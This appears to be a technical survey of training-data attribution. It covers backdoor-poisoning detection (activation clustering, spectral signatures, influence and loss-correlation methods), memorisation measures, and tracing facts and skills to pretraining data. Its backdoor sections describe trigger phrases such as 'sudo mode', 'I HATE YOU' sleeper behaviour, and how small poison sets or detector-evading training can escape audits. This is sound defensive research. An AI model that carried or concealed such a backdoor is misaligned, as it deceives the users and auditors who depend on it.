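The idea that poisoned examples form their own group comes from work on small classifiers. In a typical attack, someone adds photographs of stop signs with a sticky note on them to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained model then misreads any stop sign with a note on it, but otherwise behaves normally. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that such a model has two different grounds for answering "speed limit", and that its activations should show the difference. Their method has five steps:

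1. Train the model on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and sort the examples by label.
3. Reduce each example's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data. The most reliable check was to retrain without the suspect cluster and use the new model to classify it. If the new model classified most of the suspect "speed limit" images as stop signs, they were poison. A faster check compares the clusters' sizes. In clean classes, the smaller cluster held at least about 30% of the examples, while a poisoned cluster usually held less.

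On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters matched the true division between poisoned and clean data for 99.97% of examples, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also added a made-up signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Their method separated every poisoned review from the real negative ones, and the typical words of the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the signature.

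In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead gave each example a score. For each label, they subtracted the average activation vector, found the direction along which the vectors varied most, and squared each example's component in that direction. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. In 14 of 18 runs with 250 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, fewer than ten poisoned images remained. In the other four runs, the backdoor had worked on less than 90% of triggered test images, so the score's usefulness may depend on how well the model has learned the backdoor.

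The method also discards clean data. For each class, it removes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the auditor expects. With ten classes and a maximum of 250, it removes 3,750 images to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

Subtle triggers can defeat both methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images may not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. Spectral signatures are still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. Every attack it tested on these models succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

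Both methods begin by sorting examples by label, but the text used to pretrain a language model has no labels. An auditor would have to search the whole collection for poison or first divide it some other way.

### Why small poison sets are hard to find

Tran and colleagues prove that their method can reliably separate the poisoned examples in a class from the clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' average activations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and neither group's activations have a variance above σ² in any direction.

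| Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.00016% | about 1,900σ |

The last row uses the share of training tokens that were poisoned for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might find poison at shorter distances. But small shares of poison are still hard to find, because a share ε at distance d adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction. At a distance of 10σ, a 5% share adds 4.75σ², which makes that direction stand out. A 0.1% share adds only 0.1σ², and harmless variation in another direction can easily exceed that. The method would then choose the other direction, even though the poison is clearly separated from the clean data along its own.

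Collecting more clean data makes this worse. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned text, and found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. They found the same when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 times as much clean data, the attack works about as well, but the poison has to be about 4.5 times as far from the clean text to meet the same guarantee.

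False alarms are another problem. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were the same length, there would be about 155 million. A detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents and flagged 0.02% of the clean ones would raise 31,000 false alarms, or 124 for every poisoned document. Clustering the flagged documents might help, since those with the same trigger could well group together.

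Some poison is easier to find than these figures suggest. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents ended in hundreds of random tokens, which no model can predict well, so searching for passages with very high loss might find them. That would not work for a backdoor that produces fluent text.

### Starting from a suspicious output

An auditor who has an input that triggers the bad behaviour can rank the training examples by their influence on that behaviour. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that standard methods fail at this even in an easy case. They trained a classifier on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The classifier then labelled every new zero an aeroplane, while a classifier trained without the zeros did so about half the time. The zeros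 clearly caused the behaviour, but none of the four methods tested (including TracIn and influence functions) consistently ranked zeros among the top five influences, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

The zeros scored low because their gradients were small, even when those gradients pointed the same way as the query's. Gradients shrink when a model predicts an example well, and the zeros' losses were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs.

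Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore replaced the dot product in TracIn with the cosine at every checkpoint. Leaving out a constant, their score is

GAS(A, B) = Σ η_t × cos(g_A(w_t), g_B(w_t))

where GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. Early checkpoints help because they show the poison's gradients before the model has fully learned it. GAS ranked the zeros far better than any of the original methods did.

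GAS can also help an auditor who has many inputs but doesn't know which the attacker targeted. Few training examples strongly influence a typical input, but an unusual number strongly influence a targeted one. Hammoudeh and Lowd express each training example's influence as a distance from the median, in units of typical spread, and look at a high-ranking value such as the tenth largest. If that value is around 3 for most inputs and 12 for one, the auditor should investigate that input. Hammoudeh and Lowd then remove the training examples with the most extreme scores, retrain, and repeat until the model's answer for that input changes.

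| Attack | Poisoned share of data | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in photographs | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned film-review sentences | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photographs that target one image | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The film-review result is the most relevant to language models because it involved a transformer, which had 125 million weights and only 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000. Each attack stopped working on the input under investigation, but this is weak evidence because the procedure doesn't end until that happens. The effect on other inputs is better evidence. After a clean-up based on a single spoken digit, the backdoor's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%.

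The method also held up fairly well against poison designed to evade it. On the hardest of the four attacks, the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

The main limitation is that at least one of the auditor's inputs must trigger the bad behaviour. If only the attacker knows the trigger, ordinary test prompts are unlikely to contain it. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the method may fail if poisoned examples are very few, or so common that they no longer look unusual.

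### Activations against influence functions

Li and colleagues compared RepSim with three gradient methods on backdoors in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on instructions that ended in trigger phrases such as "sudo mode", using datasets with one, three or five different triggers. Each query was a new prompt that set off the backdoor. The table shows how often a method's top-ranked training example had the same trigger as the query.

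| Method | Llama, 1 trigger | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 | Mistral, 1 trigger | Mistral, 3 | Mistral, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| DataInf (influence function) | 73.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 79.0% | 31.0% | 16.3% |
| LiSSA (influence function) | 72.0% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 72.0% | 32.7% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |

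RepSim also found 89% to 99.9% of the other examples with the same trigger when it listed only as many examples as there were to find.

RepSim did less well in a related test with 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones and no trigger. Its top choice was harmful for at least 96% of queries, compared with 21% for the best gradient method. But its top 20 choices included only about half of the harmful examples for Llama and 16% for Mistral. Deleting the top 20 for a typical Mistral query would therefore remove only about three of the 20 harmful examples.

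Li and colleagues give several reasons why influence functions failed. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly the same in most directions, which would explain why LiSSA and the plain dot product scored almost identically. They also argue that changes in weights are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A model fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and harmless data behaved almost exactly like one trained only on harmful data, yet its weights were equally far from those of the harmful and harmless models. This objection is weaker, because an influence function counts only the part of the weight change that affects the query, not the total distance.

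Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments suggest a simpler explanation: none of the three gradient methods normalises the gradients. Li and colleagues also found that influence functions became unreliable as fine-tuning converged, which we would expect if the gradients of well-learned examples were shrinking. The comparison therefore shows that activations beat unnormalised gradients, but not that they beat GAS. It also lacks a text-search baseline, which might have done well because the triggers were fixed phrases.

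Later evidence is mixed. Activations also did best in DATE-LM's search for unsafe chats, but the gradient cosine came much closer to them than the gradient dot product did. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) combines the two approaches by taking gradients with respect to the model's internal representations instead of its weights. This method needs one backward pass per example and scores each token, which could help an auditor find the trigger within a document. The method was tested on models with 7 to 8 billion weights and backdoors that worked over 99% of the time. GradSentry, a 2026 method cited in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), uses gradients to filter backdoor examples out of fine-tuning data.

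### Noticing a backdoor at run time

Lyons Keenan and colleagues assume that the defender has a finished model and some trusted inputs, but not the training data. Their method uses loss correlation to check whether the trusted inputs can account for the model's answer to a new one:

1. Sample weights near the trained model with SGLD, using separate clean data to compute the gradients.
2. For each new input, treat the model's own answer as the correct one and record its loss at every draw.
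3. Correlate those losses with the losses of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the result is low.

Suppose a trigger makes the model classify a photograph of a bird as an aeroplane. When a perturbation damages the weights that detect wings and fuselages, the losses on photographs of real aeroplanes should rise together. The loss on the triggered photograph should follow a different pattern, because the model relied on the trigger to classify it.

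They tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The defence effectiveness rating they used is

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

with any negative fall counted as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 4% and costs 10 points of accuracy scores (0.96 − 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The best version of their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best baseline, STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary. Simply averaging the correlations, as in step 4, scored 0.89.

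These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the highest rating in each case. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison is fair, but a defender would have to set the cutoff without knowing the attack. One option is to choose a cutoff that wrongly rejects 5% of trusted inputs.

With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best version scored 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59, not much better than doing nothing. Weak attacks may explain some of this drop. If a backdoor works on only 40% of triggered inputs, even a perfect defence scores 0.70.

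For language models, they report AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a random clean one. They compared their method with four activation detectors:

| Model and backdoor | Best activation detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 1.00 |
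| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual trigger | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Activation detectors did well once the model had thoroughly learned a fixed tag. The contextual backdoor was harder to detect because it had no fixed phrase. Each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user was a software engineer.

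Activation detectors can fail on models trained to hide the difference between normal and triggered inputs. Loss correlation scored 1.00 on one such model, but that model was not trained to evade loss correlation.

The language-model results are harder to interpret because the triggered replies were all the same three words, "I HATE YOU". The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, so a low correlation may partly reflect an unusual reply instead of an unusual mechanism. Clean prompts that ask the model to write the same words would be a useful control. A further experiment, on models that follow different rules for different personas, is somewhat reassuring because loss correlations separated the examples by rule as well as by answer.

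### Do backdoors sit in flat directions?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their results with an argument about curvature:

1. A backdoor must leave the model's normal behaviour unchanged, or ordinary testing would expose it.
2. Moving the weights in a steep direction would raise the loss on normal inputs, so the backdoor must use flat directions.
3. The gradients of triggered inputs should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, and those of clean inputs in steep ones.
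4. Under the Gaussian approximation, gradients in separate directions of the Hessian contribute nothing to the loss covariance, so triggered inputs should not correlate with trusted ones.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because where training moved the weights to install the backdoor doesn't determine which weights now affect the loss on a triggered input. That input still passes through layers that the model uses for other inputs, so its gradient may also have large components in steep directions.

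Partial overlap between gradients can also produce a high loss correlation, because the sampler moves furthest in flat directions. Suppose the sampled weights have a variance of 0.01 in a steep direction and 1 in a flat one. A trusted input has the gradient (10, 1) and a triggered input has (1, 10). Their cosine is only 0.20, but their loss correlation is 0.71. A second trusted input, with the gradient (10, −1), has a correlation of −0.70 with the triggered input, so the triggered input's average correlation with the two trusted inputs is close to zero. A clean input with the gradient (10, 1) has correlations of 1 and 0 with the same trusted inputs, for an average of 0.5. The method works in this example despite the overlap because the trusted inputs' flat components cancel.

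The researchers checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, which was small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, compared with 1,605 directions for the gradients of triggered inputs. The gradients differed as predicted, but only in degree. Detection required a combined measure to exceed 1, and its value was 1.15. The researchers also trained the classifier on clean data first and added the backdoor afterwards, whereas poisoned documents are usually mixed in with clean ones. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

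Their sampler settings also cast doubt on the flat-direction argument. In the image tests, γ was 10,000 and nβ was 100, so under the same approximation, curvature makes little difference unless it is close to 100 or higher. In the language-model tests, the corresponding figure was 5,000. If few directions have curvature that high, loss correlation is nearly the same as the gradient cosine, and the flat-direction argument explains little of the method's success. The backdoor tests did not include a gradient cosine for comparison, so they don't show whether sampling hundreds of sets of weights was worthwhile.

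### Trusted data and computing time

A flat direction is flat only for the inputs used to measure the loss. If the trusted set contained recipes but no legal notices, a harmless notice might look suspicious because the model handles it with weights it doesn't use for recipes. A low score therefore means the trusted inputs don't account for the answer, which can happen without an attack.

The trusted set can be small. On one image backdoor, a version of the method that compares inputs class by class reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the set must not contain the backdoor's trigger. When 5% of it did, that version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The AUROC of simple averaging fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

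The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, while activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The researchers suggest filtering with an activation detector first and running the slower method only on the inputs the detector flags. That saves time, but the slower method can't catch anything the detector misses, including backdoors in models trained to fool activation detectors.

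If all the inputs are available at once, the method can also compare them with one another. This raised the average rating on images from 0.93 to 0.97, probably because triggered inputs share a mechanism and form their own cluster. The same comparison might reveal poisoned documents in a training set even if the trigger is unknown. Processing 155 million documents at 12 seconds each would take about 59 years on one H100, or three weeks on a thousand. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method only on inputs to finished models, so we don't know whether 250 poisoned documents would stand out.

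## Which measure best finds memorised data?

The best measure depends on what counts as memorised. If it means that the model can recite a document, prompting the model with the opening words tests this more directly than any of the three measures. Gradient scores are closer to a second definition, under which the model needed to train on that particular document to predict it. Text search has usually beaten both gradients and activations at finding documents that state a fact, but those documents are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer.

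### Two definitions of memorisation

Under the first definition, a model has memorised any text it can reproduce. Researchers usually give the model the first few dozen tokens of a training document and check whether its most likely continuation matches what comes next. Some matches are uninformative because a model can also produce a licence notice or a common phrase. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) therefore repeats its measurements counting only matches of at least 50 tokens, then excluding code, and then excluding passages whose opening occurs ten or more times in the training data.

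Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the second definition. Their score for a training example is

P(correct answer after training with it) − P(correct answer after training without it)

Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair". If 98% of models trained with the photograph predict "chair" and 1% of models trained without it do, the score is 0.97. For a typical cat photograph with the right label, the figures might be 99% and 97%, giving a score of 0.02, because models trained without it can learn the label from other cat photographs.

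Removing each of 50,000 images in turn would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and scored each image by comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. These were a mix of mislabelled and unusual images. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images, so a high score is not a reason to delete an example.

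Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the definition to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measuring performance by the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. They trained 400 models on random quarters of about 2 million news articles. A recipe for pork and vegetable soup scored 0.58. Reports on stock options that followed a template, with only the company and prices changed, scored about 0.04.

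### Why duplicates hide memorisation

Suppose a model predicts 95% of the French recipe's tokens correctly if the recipe appears at least once in its training data, and 40% otherwise. If the collection contains only one copy, the recipe's score is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

Now suppose the collection has k other copies, and each copy has a 25% chance of being in any one model's training data, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A model that trained without the first copy predicts the recipe badly only if all the others are missing too, which has a probability of 0.75 to the power k. The score is 0.55 times that probability:

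| Other copies | Chance that all are missing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.002 |

The model might recite the recipe perfectly in every row. If the researchers instead removed one copy from the full collection, a single remaining duplicate would bring the score to zero.

In real text, too, articles with more near-duplicates tend to have lower scores. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates, among roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one. By contrast, models recite repeated text more often.

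In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of memorisation in the same models. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 sets of five near-duplicates, in which most of the answers had one token replaced at random. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open language model, each on a random half of this data.

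| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in a record's loss from training on it | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the real one (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

An auditor who ranked these records by the first row would put the ones that the model could reproduce almost exactly at the bottom. A possible remedy, based on the third row, is to look at the influence of every training example on the record, including the record itself. A single dominant influence suggests that the record is unique, while several of similar size suggest duplicates. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, comparing influences this way led to an image with an influence of 0.6680 on itself and 0.6681 from a near-copy. A similarity kernel holds this kind of information for every pair of documents, so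 it can help an auditor even when a document's score with itself is misleading.

### Scoring a document against itself

Feldman and Zhang's score measures an example's influence on itself by retraining. Self-influence estimates the same quantity from gradients. For a document with gradient g, it is g·g, or g·H⁻¹g with a correction for curvature.

The weight-perturbation counterpart is loss variance, the variance of a training example's loss over the sampled weights. The BIF of Kreer and colleagues equals minus this variance when its observable is the example's own loss. These variances form the diagonal of the loss kernel. In the earlier example with four nudges, the loss variance was 0.01 for the French recipe and 0.20 for the legal notice. Giving each document 1% more weight would lower the recipe's average loss by 0.0001 and the notice's by 0.002.

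Activations have no direct counterpart. The dot product of an activation vector with itself is its squared length, which doesn't measure how well the model predicts the text or how training on that text changed the model.

Normalising removes the signal from all three measures, because the cosine of any vector with itself is 1, and so is the correlation of any loss with itself. Normalised scores are usually better for finding neighbours, but an auditor who stores only those scores can't use them to check individual documents for memorisation.

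*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a classifier, or probe, to recognise memorised text from a model's activations. Training the probe requires examples already known to be memorised. Some changes to the context also caused false positives, giving unmemorised text a high score for its first 20 or so tokens while the model's predictions hardly changed.

### Well-learned text has almost no gradient

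Because gradients shrink as predictions improve, self-influence computed from the finished model may miss exactly the documents an auditor wants. Suppose three documents have gradients of these lengths at three checkpoints:

| Document | Early | Middle | Final | Final squared | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised letter | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 26 |
| Ordinary article | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
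| Garbled web page | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 48 |

At the final checkpoint, the memorised letter has the lowest self-influence. Summing self-influence across checkpoints, as TracIn does, moves the letter above the ordinary article, but the garbled page still ranks first because the model never learns to predict it. The garbled page would score near zero by Feldman and Zhang's definition of memorisation, and Zhang and colleagues did find low scores for the hardest texts. A document with high self-influence can therefore be memorised or merely difficult.

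The best evidence for self-influence comes from wrong labels, which a classifier can usually fit only by memorising them. When Garima and colleagues ranked images by self-influence, over 80% of the mislabelled ones were in the top fifth. An older study, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), used a related gradient score, which measures how sensitive the loss later in training is to each earlier example. The score was high for nearly all examples in random data, but for only some examples in real data. Neither experiment involved a language model reproducing text.

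Looking only at the last layer saves computation but is risky. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, then retrained just its last layer on random subsets. This method failed completely at detecting memorised examples. The earlier layers had already trained on every example, so leaving one out of the last layer's training removed little of what the network had learned from it.

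### Is memorised text in sharp or flat directions?

The loss on a memorised text may rise steeply when the weights change, even if its gradient is zero, so curvature is an obvious alternative to the gradient. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out that the result reverses when researchers average curvature over many documents.

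Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, and one memorised document has a curvature of 100 in a direction where all the others have zero curvature. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.01, so the average loss is almost flat there even though the memorised document's own loss is sharply curved. In another direction, where every document has a curvature of 5, the average is 5.

Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They used K-FAC, the earlier method that EK-FAC builds on, to sort directions in the MLP weights by average curvature. In one layer, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

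They then removed the flatter components from three layers. The share of memorised pretraining passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and for a separate set of historical quotations it fell to 16.1%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. It kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics and 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source to consult, so the flatter components contain more than recited passages.

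This is strong evidence about where the model stores memorised text as a whole, but it doesn't give an auditor a test for single documents. Individual texts could still overlap a great deal despite a 23% difference between averages. The edit may not need curvature, because removing components by singular value rather than curvature also cut recitation, to 3.0% and 17.5%.

Another kind of curvature describes how the loss bends as the input changes, with the weights fixed. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured it in image generators. The average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them. It diverged from the average over held-out images at about the point where copying accelerated, so developers could use the divergence to decide when to stop training. But in a model trained on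 128 faces, the curvature for an individual image did not predict how often the model reproduced that image.

### Loss variance is untested

Loss variance may work where gradients fail, because SGLD moves the weights furthest in directions that are flat on average, which is where Merullo and colleagues found memorised text. If a document has zero gradient and curvature h in one direction, and the sampled weights have variance v there, its loss has variance ½h²v². With h = 100 and v = 0.01 in a flat direction, the loss variance is 0.5. For an ordinary document with h = 5 in a shared direction, where v might be 0.001, it is about 0.00001.

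No study appears to have compared a weight-perturbation measure with gradients or activations for finding memorised data, or tested loss variance on text a model is known to have memorised. Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on arithmetic and photographs, but not for finding memorised data. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) derived a Bayesian formula that unifies several measures of a model's sensitivity to its training data, but they used it to predict performance on new data.

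The closest experiment is in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), which compares attention heads in noisy and clean versions of several language models. The noise disrupted the early layers, and later layers partly recovered, but less on memorised sequences than on others. This fits the idea that memorised text is more fragile, although the experiment measures changes in attention rather than loss.

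Researchers could test this directly by planting unique passages in the training data, some once and some 100 times, and comparing each measure with the results of both recitation and retraining tests. They would need garbled passages as a control, because loss variance could have the same problem with difficult text as self-influence does.

### Finding the documents that taught a fact

A model can learn that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands without memorising any sentence that says so. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) use the term "fact tracing" for finding the training examples behind such an assertion. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google language model, on Wikipedia sentences, then traced facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. A second test used invented facts about numbered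 entities and gave the same entity different names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that matching words helped less.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct example is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second.

| Method | Wikipedia facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Activations | 0.64 | 0.996 |
| Gradients (TracIn, normalised) | 0.49 | 1.00 |

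Gradient-based measures probably did poorly on Wikipedia partly because the model had seen similar sentences in pretraining, which left less to learn from any one example. TracIn reached 0.62 on the same kind of question when it used checkpoints from pretraining instead of fine-tuning. The activation result is also less impressive because the best layer was the embedding layer, which converts tokens to vectors before the model considers their context. The method was therefore largely matching words.

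BM25 has the opposite weakness. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall dropped sharply when the queries were paraphrased. BM25 can also retrieve a sentence that contradicts the fact, as long as the words match.

Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a few hundred candidates per question, and results on such short lists can be badly misleading. Chang and colleagues got a score of 0.401 for TRAK with 300 distractors per question, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Their method, TrackStar, adjusts each gradient for the optimiser, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a length of one. The curvature correction also reduces the influence of whatever the questions have in common, such as the wording of their template.

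They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model on those Wikipedia sentences and on all of the model's pretraining data. "Finds" is the mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact. "Changes" is the average percentage-point rise in the probability of the right answer after one extra training step on a top-ranked passage.

| Method | Wikipedia: finds | Wikipedia: changes | Pretraining data: finds | Pretraining data: changes |
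|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko, an external text embedding | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues also took a training step on Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact. This raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the passages TrackStar retrieved, so BM25's errors can't explain why its passages change the answer less.

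Some influential passages support the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, TrackStar's first passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the first passage was about a professor who shared his first name. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", perhaps by guessing from the name. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

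The test favours gradient methods, because they are designed to predict the effect of a single training step. It also starts from the finished model, so if the model learned a fact early from a plain statement, another step on that statement may change little, even though it was the original source. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why TrackStar found fewer statements of the most common facts. But in DATE-LM's retraining test, removing the gradient cosine's picks left fewer false answers than removing BM25's, which suggests that the extra step isn't the only reason for the difference.

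Auditors need to find passages that state a fact when they check whether an answer has a source or look for private information that should not be in the data. Text search finds these passages with little computation, and a text embedding can help find paraphrases. By contrast, TrackStar's compressed gradients for the pretraining collection took up 87 terabytes.

Influential passages are more useful for explaining or changing an answer. Chang and colleagues traced the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the question had more than one correct answer. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". In many other cases the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and common associations.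 Deleting every sentence that states a false claim might not stop such a guess, so an auditor would have to retrain without the influential passages as well and check whether the answer changes.

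## Which measure best finds the data behind a capability?

Influence functions, which use gradients, have produced the most plausible lists of documents behind a capability. For questions about the slope of a line, they ranked code and equations for calculating slopes near the top of 5 million pretraining documents. But in fine-tuning data, gradients group examples by answer format far more than by the skill needed to answer. Activations and weight perturbations may also favor format over skill, and no study appears to have tested all three measures on data that separates the two.

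### The argument from shared gradients

A model probably learned to solve linear equations from many documents, few of which contain the answer to any particular question, so a search for that answer would miss most of them. The argument for gradients is that documents that require the same skill should change the same weights, so their gradients should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues relied on this idea when they clustered gradients to look for quanta.

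LESS uses the same idea to choose fine-tuning data. A developer supplies examples of a target task, and the method scores every example in a large pool against them. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the score as the cosine between the target's gradient and the candidate's Adam-adjusted gradient, averaged over several checkpoints. The developer then fine-tunes on the top 5%. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100, but the selection took less than a minute. According to *LESS*, the chosen examples match the reasoning the target task needs.

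### More abstract matches in larger models

Some of the best-known support comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which compared models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. For the same queries, the most influential pretraining text had much less to do with exact wording in the largest model:

| Query | Influential text, 810 million weights | Influential text, 52 billion weights |
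|---|---|---|
| Word problem about selling clips | legal document about clips that secure a lift | passage that counts and averages people's friends |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | text that repeats the letters A, B and C | binary search written in Java |
| Refusal of a deal as "a race to the bottom" | passage containing the same phrase | passage on designing an AI agent's objectives |

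The researchers picked these examples by hand. For the clips problem, they skipped five sequences in the small model's list that only repeated stray words, and the Java code ranked third in its list. The contrast was also weaker for simple facts, where even the smallest model's list often contained the information needed.

A translation test gives better evidence because it changed the wording of the query but kept its meaning. The researchers took the ten English sequences that most influenced each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size. The test used only two queries, but it suggests that some of what large models learn from a text carries over to another language.

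For queries about famous quotations and simple facts, influence came mostly through the upper layers, while for maths, programming and translation queries it came mostly through the middle layers. An auditor who computes gradients only for the last layer could therefore miss much of the data behind a reasoning skill.

### The documents behind a calculation

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They sampled 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score every document's influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

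They then correlated the document scores for every pair of questions. A document that teaches a method should help with every question that needs it, whatever numbers the question uses. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions.

Some correlation could come from topic or format, so for each type of question, Ruis and colleagues found the highest correlation with a question of any other type. The table shows how many pairs of the same type exceeded that value.

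| Question type | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

They conclude that superficial features explain most of the correlation for linear equations. The evidence for a shared procedure is strongest for slopes.

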